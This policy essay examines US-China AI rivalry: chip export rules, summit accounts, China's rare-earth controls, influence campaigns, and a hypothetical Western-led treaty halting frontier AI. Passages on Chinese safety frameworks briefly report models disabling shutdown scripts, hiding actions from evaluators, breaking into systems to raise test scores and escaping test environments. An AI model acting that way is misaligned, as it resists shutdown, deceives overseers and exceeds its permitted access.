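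The rule deals with rented computing power. A Chinese laboratory can send its code and data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train a model there on American chips and download the finished weights. No chip enters China, so controls on shipments to China do not stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, describes two main changes:

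- Advanced chips need an American licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion to China. Qualifying customers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, though the exporter must report the transaction.

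The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip they produce for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data-centre access at 12 million points of total processing performance, the score Washington has used for chips since 2022. That equals 2,500 chips at the original limit of 4,800. The best current chips score several times higher, so a few hundred of them could reach the threshold. A university department or small start-up could probably still rent what it needs, but a laboratory training a frontier model could not.

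The effect on Chinese laboratories could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Business Times report, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot AI expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all foreign computing power. That is a worst case, because Washington may grant some licences and smugglers will probably get some chips through. But such a loss would slow one of the companies closest to the American frontier, which is what Amodei had asked for in September.

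Bessent argued that China was already turning away from American chips. He told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chip they could buy with a licence, while China built its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. But Chinese companies may still want to rent better chips abroad than they can buy at home, and the new rule restricts such rentals.

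The rule strengthens the complaint that Washington wants to keep AI's benefits for American companies. A Malaysian data-centre operator now needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor could import without one. This exemption favours American owners whatever its purpose. Washington can argue that American companies are easier to police, and the bureau says it still wants the world to adopt American technology. Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries affected, are also founding members of WAICO.

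Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 17 November, calling the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying a country's laws to conduct outside its borders, which describes the rule well. Guo also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. As reported, he did not mention the exemption for American companies, though it was probably his best argument for a foreign audience.

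The commerce ministry said the same day that the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". No published outcome of the May or September meetings included a promise of chip access for China, so the ministry could appeal only to general commitments such as fairness and respect.

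### Shenzhen: three claims about one meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the two governments gave different accounts of what had happened on AI.

Catherine Thorbecke recalls in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's brief news summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), calls them "minimum guardrails". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. His two remarks are compatible if he meant light arrangements such as the incident channel, but hard to reconcile if guardrails would impose any requirements on laboratories.

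The phrase "always remains under human control" comes from the Chinese side. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributes this proposal to Xi alone and does not say that Trump accepted it. That wording is probably deliberate, since Xinhua writes in the same readout that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The readout does not mention guardrails.

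The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would need human involvement under the first version of the understanding, but might not under the second.

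Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Xi may well have agreed to something similar, since he had accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, had suggested extending that principle to other strategic weapons, but thought even this needed more discussion about definitions. Bessent described a much wider commitment. Beijing has not confirmed the understanding, so the only accounts of it come from the US side, which has given two versions.

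The next session of the AI dialogue was also due in November. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report mentions it, so whether it took place is unclear.

Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could quote that argument to support their claim that Washington uses safety to justify its dominance.

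### Two proposals of 30 November

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

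The same day, Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The Compact and Amodei's new measures are both harder to attack as technological hegemony than his September plan was. China is a member of the G20 and could help write the Compact, whose central principle Xi had put to Trump eleven days earlier. Amodei's new measures restrict his own company. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A Chinese critic could reasonably call so short a delay a gesture, and add that holding back new models leaves the most capable ones inside one American company.

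### Did the charge weaken?

The commerce ministry's statements offer the best comparison, because it responded to American measures both before and after the September summit. On 9 September, its reply on distillation used both "technological hegemony" and "monopoly on computing power". On 20 October, it responded to the American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and to sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry accuses Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, then asks it to make good use of the AI dialogue. The ministry's November statement on chips was similar.

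The absence of "hegemony" in November is more significant than its absence in October, because rented chips have much more to do with a monopoly on computing power than distillation does. The ministry had a better occasion for the charge than in September and apparently chose not to use the word. The evidence is only a handful of statements, and their English versions may leave things out. If the change was deliberate, the trade truce may explain it just as well as the AI talks do.

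Both ministries still accused Washington of using security as a pretext to hold China back, and they still threatened to retaliate. The talks also let them argue that new restrictions went back on what the leaders had agreed.

There is little sign that the ministries passed the stronger language to other speakers. Chinese commentators and the Global Times were already using it in July and September, before the leaders announced the dialogue. Xi had also already avoided the word "hegemony" in his July speech. The charge mostly continued during the talks, in milder terms.

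Beijing also kept making its case to developing countries. On 26 October Guo said every country had a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). This claim is more specific than the Initiative's equal right to develop AI, though Guo did not say whether those capabilities include advanced chips.

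That message fits poorly with private talks between the two strongest AI powers. Sun insists that cooperation with Washington is not meant to create a "G2" that runs the world. An incident channel does not obstruct other countries, but if the two governments also agreed on how to test advanced models and expected others to follow, developing countries could accuse China of excluding them from rule-making, the same accusation China has made against the United States.

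## What China's conduct shows about its sincerity

Whether Chinese officials are sincere about technological hegemony involves three separate questions. Do they believe that the United States uses its lead in technology to dominate other countries? Does China follow the rule it wants Washington to follow? Would China accept limits on frontier AI that bound both countries equally? The answers can differ, since an official can honestly resent American export controls while drafting Chinese ones, and a government with a long record of hypocrisy may still sign a fair treaty because it needs one.

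### What officials believe

Chinese leaders argue in private, so outsiders have to judge the leaders' beliefs by their Chinese-language publications and their actions.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a technical document, came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Most of the risks it lists are familiar to engineers, such as false outputs, poisoned training data and faulty chips. But the section on computing infrastructure also lists the risk that "individual countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services.

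The passage in TC260's framework suggests that the complaint has moved from speeches into the advice that Chinese developers receive, and a company that expects to lose its suppliers will plan differently. However, the wording closely follows the 2023 Initiative, so TC260 may have been repeating the leadership's phrases. Thorbecke (2026) also points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that TC260 published the framework in English, clearly for Western readers. The passage is good evidence that the official line has spread, but weaker evidence that the engineers who wrote it had thought about the complaint.

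Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in a government outlet on 13 September that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger China's most important computer systems, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Security ministers have professional reasons to raise alarms, but his warning is hard to reconcile with the view that American companies invented the danger to keep China down.

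Some Chinese specialists also discuss these dangers without mentioning hegemony. Hu Naying (2026) works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In October, Hu wrote in Xinhua Daily Telegraph about frontier models that had broken out of tests and entered real systems. The institute had reproduced such behaviour in some models under particular test conditions. Hu cautioned that this did not prove AI was generally out of control, and described American, British and European safety testing as part of an international trend. Ma Xingjun, a Fudan University researcher who studies self-improving AI, told the Shanghai news site The Paper in September that talk of AI doom was exaggerated. But he attributed the calls for a slowdown to fear of wasted investment and of powerful agents escaping control, and did not mention a plan to contain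 China.

Censorship makes it hard to know how many people agree with the official line. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, writes that the authorities have censored articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools or asking whether China is becoming an "AI island". Without such articles, it is hard to tell how many educated Chinese think their own government is part of the problem. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

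Censors allow complaints about lost jobs and scams, particularly if the writer presents them as suggestions for responsible governance. Published agreement with the charge of hegemony is weak evidence of sincerity, because people who reject the charge may not be able to publish. Company founders have also learned to be careful. Wang notes that American AI executives speak as if designing a civilisation, while their Chinese counterparts leave the large questions to the state.

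Chinese officials very probably believe their central accusation, that the United States is trying to hold China back, since Sullivan and Amodei both said openly that they wanted a larger American lead. The evidence that officials think the safety warnings are false is much weaker, and Chen's article is evidence that they do not.

### China's own export controls

In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and chipmaking, are a good test of whether it follows that principle, because China dominates the market for them as American companies dominate the market for AI chips.

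China began to control exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The most far-reaching of the new rules was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required companies to get Chinese approval to export dual-use (civilian and military) goods if the goods contained even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. The rule covered foreign companies and some goods made outside China, notably parts for chips and AI equipment, so a Korean company could have needed Beijing's permission to ship a component to Germany.

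Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) sets out the technical thresholds. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* describes them as almost identical to the core of the American controls.

| | American chip controls | Chinese notice of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods | Cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology | Covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths |
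| Chipmaking thresholds | Logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below; flash memory with at least 128 layers | Logic chips at 14 nanometres or below; memory with at least 256 layers |
| Treatment of applications | Presumption of denial for most advanced chips going to China | Case-by-case review for these chips and for AI with military potential |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, and broader since November | Suspended until January 2027 |

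The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compared the notice with American rules on foreign-made goods, but found that China's notice covered a wide range of commercial items without reference to their national security uses. In November 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction" over data centres in other countries, thirteen months after China had written a rule with much the same reach.

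Beijing suspended Notice 61 and five other notices on 7 November 2025, after trade talks with Washington, and has since extended the suspension by two months. Lawyers still recommend that companies prepare for the rules because Beijing has not abolished them (e.g. CTILS, *Chambers Global Practice Guides*, 2026).

A separate 2024 notice banned most sales to the United States of dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony, which are important in chips and weapons. China has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), but a ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi said the controls protect China's national security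 and help prevent greater instability in the world, a defence that an American official could also make of US chip controls.

China's controls fit the phrase "coercive measures" better than the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023. Beijing suspended its controls as part of a bargain, whereas Washington had not named any concession it would accept in return for the chips.

Beijing's best defence is that it was the weaker party and needed something to trade. This is a reasonable account of how China has treated the United States, since years of complaints about American controls had little effect and Beijing relaxed its own controls when Washington negotiated. But it does not explain why Notice 61 also covered companies in countries that had done nothing to China, including developing countries whose right to technology Beijing says it defends.

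### Foreign AI services and the aim to lead

Restrictions on both sides close the Chinese market to American AI services. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China. Chinese law requires companies that offer generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to security or social stability. Wang writes that tests of leading Chinese models have found systematic limits on what they say about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. An American company could not simply offer its ordinary chatbot to the Chinese public, even if both the company and Washington wanted it to.

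Chinese officials can fairly complain that Anthropic denied China a model that would help it find weaknesses in its own software. But the "equal rights to develop and use AI" in the Initiative belong to countries, and the Chinese government decides which AI its citizens may use.

Beijing has also stopped technology from leaving China. When the American company Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus executives from travelling abroad during an investigation, then blocked the deal on national security grounds. Many governments screen foreign takeovers, so the decision is not unusual. But Beijing applied the concept of national security to a private AI company, and Chinese officials often accuse Washington of stretching that concept to cover commercial technology.

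China's conduct on rare earths reveals more about its sincerity than its 2017 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which American critics often cite. That goal does not contradict China's charge of hegemony, which concerns how a country uses its advantage. In rare earths, China already has the kind of dominance it hopes to achieve in AI, and in 2025 it used that dominance to claim a say over trade between other countries.

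### Open-weight models and aid

China's record on open-weight models is much better. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released strong models that anyone, including American competitors, can download. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

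Chinese state media acknowledge that China's motives for releasing open models are partly commercial. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) observes that "openness creates influence, but it also creates opportunities for competitors", since American companies can build Chinese innovations into their own products. The article argues that China should go beyond releasing models and create a whole system of chips, software, data, cloud services and industrial applications. Customers who started with a free model could then come to depend on Chinese suppliers for the rest of the system.

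Still, a free model is useful whatever its developer's motives, and nobody can take it back. But the companies could stop releasing new ones, and Beijing could cite safety if it wanted them to stop. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the previous edition of the safety framework. In the new edition, TC260 warns that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards.

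If Beijing eventually kept its best models at home for security reasons, it would be doing what it now criticizes Washington for. Chinese companies have had less to lose from openness while American companies have had the strongest models, so the policy has not yet been seriously tested.

In October 2026, China published a progress report on its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, an aid plan it had announced two years earlier. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had kept its word and taken major and practical steps, according to China News Service. Most of the achievements he named were diplomatic: the 2024 UN resolution, the Group of Friends and the plan itself. He said the report contained results, practical experience and case studies, but he gave no figures.

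Guo said the report treats access to technology as the start and independent development as the goal. China and its partners would jointly supply "models, data, talent and other elements". The other elements may include computing power, which a country needs in large amounts to develop AI independently, but Guo did not name it. China has delivered training and some working systems abroad, so it has at least partly acted on its promises. But China's own account, which gives no figures, is poor evidence of how much the recipients gained.

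The question about consistency has the best evidence of the three, because export notices are public documents. China has shared AI when sharing helped its companies and diplomacy. It has used the methods it condemns when it had market power of its own or wanted to protect its political system.

### Covert posts about American data centres

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* after banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it thought probably came from China. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China.

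OpenAI named one of the campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as ordinary Americans on X, where they posted short comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. They also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how to build convincing accounts and avoid detection.

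The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", directly accused the United States of hegemony. Its operators ordered cartoons that portrayed the country as seeking technological dominance and the power to make the rules, and specified that these should show Trump but never Xi. They also generated posts about American "hegemonism", and worked in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. One user called the accounts a "water army" (水军), a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a website with comments. Some prompts contained vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators.

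Most of the posts in both campaigns received little or no response, and OpenAI placed the campaigns in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's chief investigator, said the debate about data centres already existed. It also cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40% supported them.

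The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research but firmly opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*. This general denial addresses none of the details. In August China Daily wrote that there was no evidence for claims that Beijing was behind opposition to data centres, without mentioning the OpenAI report. The newspaper did have a good example of a false accusation, made by Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor. He had claimed on Fox News that Chinese money was funding campaigners in Utah, then admitted that he had no evidence, and the channel apologised on air.

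OpenAI had a stake in its findings because it depends on the data centres that the posts attacked. It also linked the second campaign to accounts that had spread false claims of a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Only OpenAI can check the account records behind its findings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. On the other hand, OpenAI admitted that the posts had almost no effect and that it could not identify some of the operators, which it probably would not have done if it had invented the threat.

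Rosen (2026) used the report to make larger claims in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the think tank AEI. He called China "extraordinarily influential" in the argument about data centres and used the findings against Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. He conceded, however, that the campaign seemed to have had little effect.

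Samm Sacks, who is credited with the phrase "small yard, high fence", gave a more convincing explanation in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), saying that Chinese state media tended to exploit stories already under way in the United States. A researcher quoted in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* also found that Americans were leading the online campaign.

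If OpenAI identified the operators correctly, people working for Chinese officials used resentment of American dominance in propaganda. They also encouraged opposition to data centres in the United States while Beijing was calling for them to be built faster elsewhere. This is consistent with wanting to slow a competitor. But the work of a contractor with provincial clients is weak evidence of national policy, and propagandists can believe what they write. OpenAI's report also does not show that Americans who want to slow AI are helping Beijing, since nearly all of them reached that view without seeing the posts.

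### Concern about risk, and consent to limits

Chinese regulators have discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI since at least September 2024, two years before Amodei's essay. In the first edition of their safety framework, they wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that a new principle in that edition was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

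TC260 goes further in the 2026 edition, warning that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their actions from evaluators and broke into outside systems to get better test scores. It also proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks from AI. Much of this could have appeared in Amodei's essay. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

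But a government can take AI's dangers seriously without agreeing to stop developing it. TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to leave room for mistakes in new technologies. None of its framework's five principles sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and people who hold that view will usually prefer regulating a technology to halting its development.

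The framework is also not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that companies do not have to follow it, although regulators could use it as a yardstick for judging them. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, admitted gaps in enforcement in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), saying that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

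China has more binding AI rules than the United States. Companies have had to register algorithms since 2022. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These safeguards are useful, but they govern what a system does in use rather than how capable it may become.

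TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI were more exact about what users typed than about dangerous models. Providers had to suspend a user who entered "illegal" or "unhealthy" text three times in a row or five times in a day. They also had to "treat with caution" any model that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the requirements gave no threshold for this. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both passages. When Chinese officials say "AI safety", they may mean control over speech as well as over machines.

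Chinese scientists have come much closer to supporting a halt. In 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, recommended that governments define "clear red lines". A system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Any developer that could not would presumably have to stop.

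The group's 2024 statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Its signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Officials are likely to consult such senior figures, but their signatures did not commit the government. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are. They describe the scholars who fear for human survival as an influential minority.

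Recent proposals from within the state system are more modest. Hu Naying recommends independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, new tests after major updates, and clear responsibility for the safety of risky training. Hu also wants China to use its technical expertise and test results to gain influence over international rules. Under Hu's proposals, a company whose model passed the tests could still train a more powerful one.

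Chinese officials do not appear to have endorsed any limit on AI models' capabilities. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not jeopardise after years of narrowing the gap.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks" their American competitors were debating, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke rightly calls acceleration the wrong answer. Chinese companies already face some of these risks, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British government testing environment in August. If many Chinese executives agree with Xu, American warnings could lead them to speed up.

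This evidence suggests Beijing would probably refuse a halt today, but it is weak because nobody has offered Beijing equal terms. Amodei's plan would have widened the American lead before the negotiations. Governments rarely restrict an important industry voluntarily while a rival does not, and Trump has also resisted new limits on AI. China's silence about ceilings therefore shows that it is unenthusiastic about them, not that it has firmly decided to refuse.

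### Tactic or conviction

A sceptic would argue that Beijing objects to losing, and that its principles would change if it took the lead. China condemned the use of supply chains for coercion, then copied the American method in rare earths, a market it dominated. According to OpenAI, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant also found fake accounts attacking Western companies that were trying to mine or process rare earths outside China. In AI, where it is behind, Beijing praises openness and equal access. The commerce ministry stopped using the word "hegemony" during a trade truce, even when Washington gave it a better reason to use the word. China accepted a nuclear test ban only when it no longer needed to test.

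One reason to think Beijing means what it says is that its charge matches the facts. American officials did want to keep China behind, and Washington has tightened the chip controls several times. Chinese leaders have also acted on the belief despite some disadvantage to China. They told their largest AI companies not to buy Nvidia chips. They cited security concerns, but the instruction also makes sense if they expect Washington to use any dependence against them. A government that fears a blockade also has a good reason to build the means to retaliate, so Beijing could copy American controls and still believe its own complaint.

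Chinese officials most likely believe their accusation against Washington but do not apply the same standard to themselves. If so, pointing out their hypocrisy would do little to change their minds, but an offer that reduced their fear of a blockade might do more.

Beijing's future decisions will be better evidence of its sincerity than more speeches. If a Chinese laboratory takes a clear lead, Beijing will have to decide whether to let it publish its best model's weights. China is also studying a general AI law, as the diplomat Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting in August. If that law required Chinese companies to stop training at a defined level of danger, it would be the first firm sign that Beijing might accept the same limit in a treaty.

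## How the charge would be made against a Western-led halt

No government has proposed a Western-led halt to frontier AI development, so any account of how Beijing would attack one must be inferred from related evidence. Researchers have published draft agreements that show what a halt would need, and Chinese officials have spent three years attacking chip controls and exclusive groups in language that would apply to a halt with little change.

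### The draft agreement

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would stop such development until it is safe, possibly for decades. Its first article is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT. China denounced the NPT for more than twenty years before joining it.

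The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴, which is a trillion trillion.
- Models that already exist could stay in use, but developers could not train them further with more than 10²³.

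These limits are low. DeepSeek used about three times the maximum to train its V3 model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum.

To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips sets a threshold nearly 50 times higher. Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and devices that switch chips off remotely. A country accused of hiding a site would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

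An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first, only the United States and China would sit on it, and each would have a veto. Other members of the agreement could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them.

Countries that stayed outside would be treated much more harshly. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would not accept their right to run large numbers of AI chips without supervision. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

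Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal for Washington and Beijing to adopt together, and they accept that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### The same terms without China

Suppose instead that the United States negotiates this text with the other G7 countries, South Korea and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The allies take China's seat on the council and open the agreement for signature. China may join, but only as an ordinary member without a veto. The allies also ban the release of powerful open-weight models, which the MIRI draft does not do.

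A Chinese spokesperson would probably begin the case against the training cap with the Initiative's statement that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Guo Jiakun's October claim that every country has a right to the capabilities for "independent AI development", which Xinhua reported, would be even more useful. Both would appeal to governments that want their own models, such as those of India, Brazil and Indonesia.

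The charge would be mostly false if it were about the level of the cap, which would hold American companies well below the scale at which they already train and leave newcomers some room. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100s could reach the cap in about 117 days, and at 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $3 million. The charge would be true of the approval process. Anyone training above a hundredth of the cap would need the inspectors' approval, and without China on the council, the inspectors would all answer to Washington and its allies. An American official could then refuse a Brazilian university's training run, while Brazil would have no such power over runs in California.

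China already has language for attacking an embargo that reserves chips for members. The Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and Lin Jian's phrase "technological blockades", which Sputnik reported in July, is easier to repeat. Chinese diplomats would call the embargo unilateral however many countries joined it, because the UN Security Council had not authorised it. Their main audience would be countries that host data centres or hope to, such as Malaysia and Thailand, which Washington's November rule has already annoyed.

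This charge would be largely true. The embargo would exist partly to make staying outside painful, which is coercion in the ordinary sense. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues name two precedents for the embargo that Beijing would gladly quote to support its case: the American chip controls, and CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Beijing could also cite the clause on attacking data centres without exaggerating it.

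The allies would have a good answer for Malaysia, which could end the embargo by joining. The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. China could also join and buy chips that Washington has denied it since 2022, but it would have to submit to a council on which it had no seat. Every council member would also have to agree before anyone sold China chipmaking machines.

Taiwan would be another obstacle, because its factories make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with nuclear inspections. If the allies admitted it as a member state instead, Beijing would refuse to join regardless of what the agreement said about AI.

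**Data-centre inspections.** The Initiative tells countries to respect one another's "national sovereignty", but that sentence is about selling AI products abroad and would be hard to apply to inspectors. More recent statements fit better. Lin called in August for respect for "all countries' digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), and Guo repeated the idea in October. The charge would be aimed at governments that suspect foreign inspectors of working for American intelligence.

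Inspection is not hegemony if the inspectors treat everyone alike. In the MIRI draft, the two powers could each check the other. Without China on the council, the same rules would become lopsided:

- The council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so Washington could block one in Virginia while Beijing could not block one in Guizhou.
- The agreement's technical staff must pass everything they learn to the American and Chinese governments. In the allied version, only Washington and perhaps its partners would receive it.
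- Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, may get lighter inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that this could look unfair, and it would look much worse if the allies decided which sites were sensitive.

The charge would therefore be true of the allied text, but not of inspections in general. A Western diplomat could also point out that the Initiative itself calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

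Scher and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop people using weights that are already public, so they would restrict only large modifications. The allies would probably want to go further and ban open-weight releases, because an outsider who downloads a powerful model can skip the training that the cap is meant to control.

Beijing would quote the Initiative's call to make AI available "under open-source terms". It could add that its new organisation, WAICO, is meant to help build an open-source ecosystem, according to Magliveras's account of the founding agreement. This argument would appeal to programmers, universities and start-ups, including many in America, and to the foreign companies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

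The charge would be right that a ban on releasing models openly would hurt Chinese companies more, since they give away many of their best models while the leading American companies sell access. The ban would also leave customers dependent on suppliers who can cut them off. Neither effect would show that the safety reason was false, and China's own standards committee has warned that a developer cannot repair every copy of a released model.

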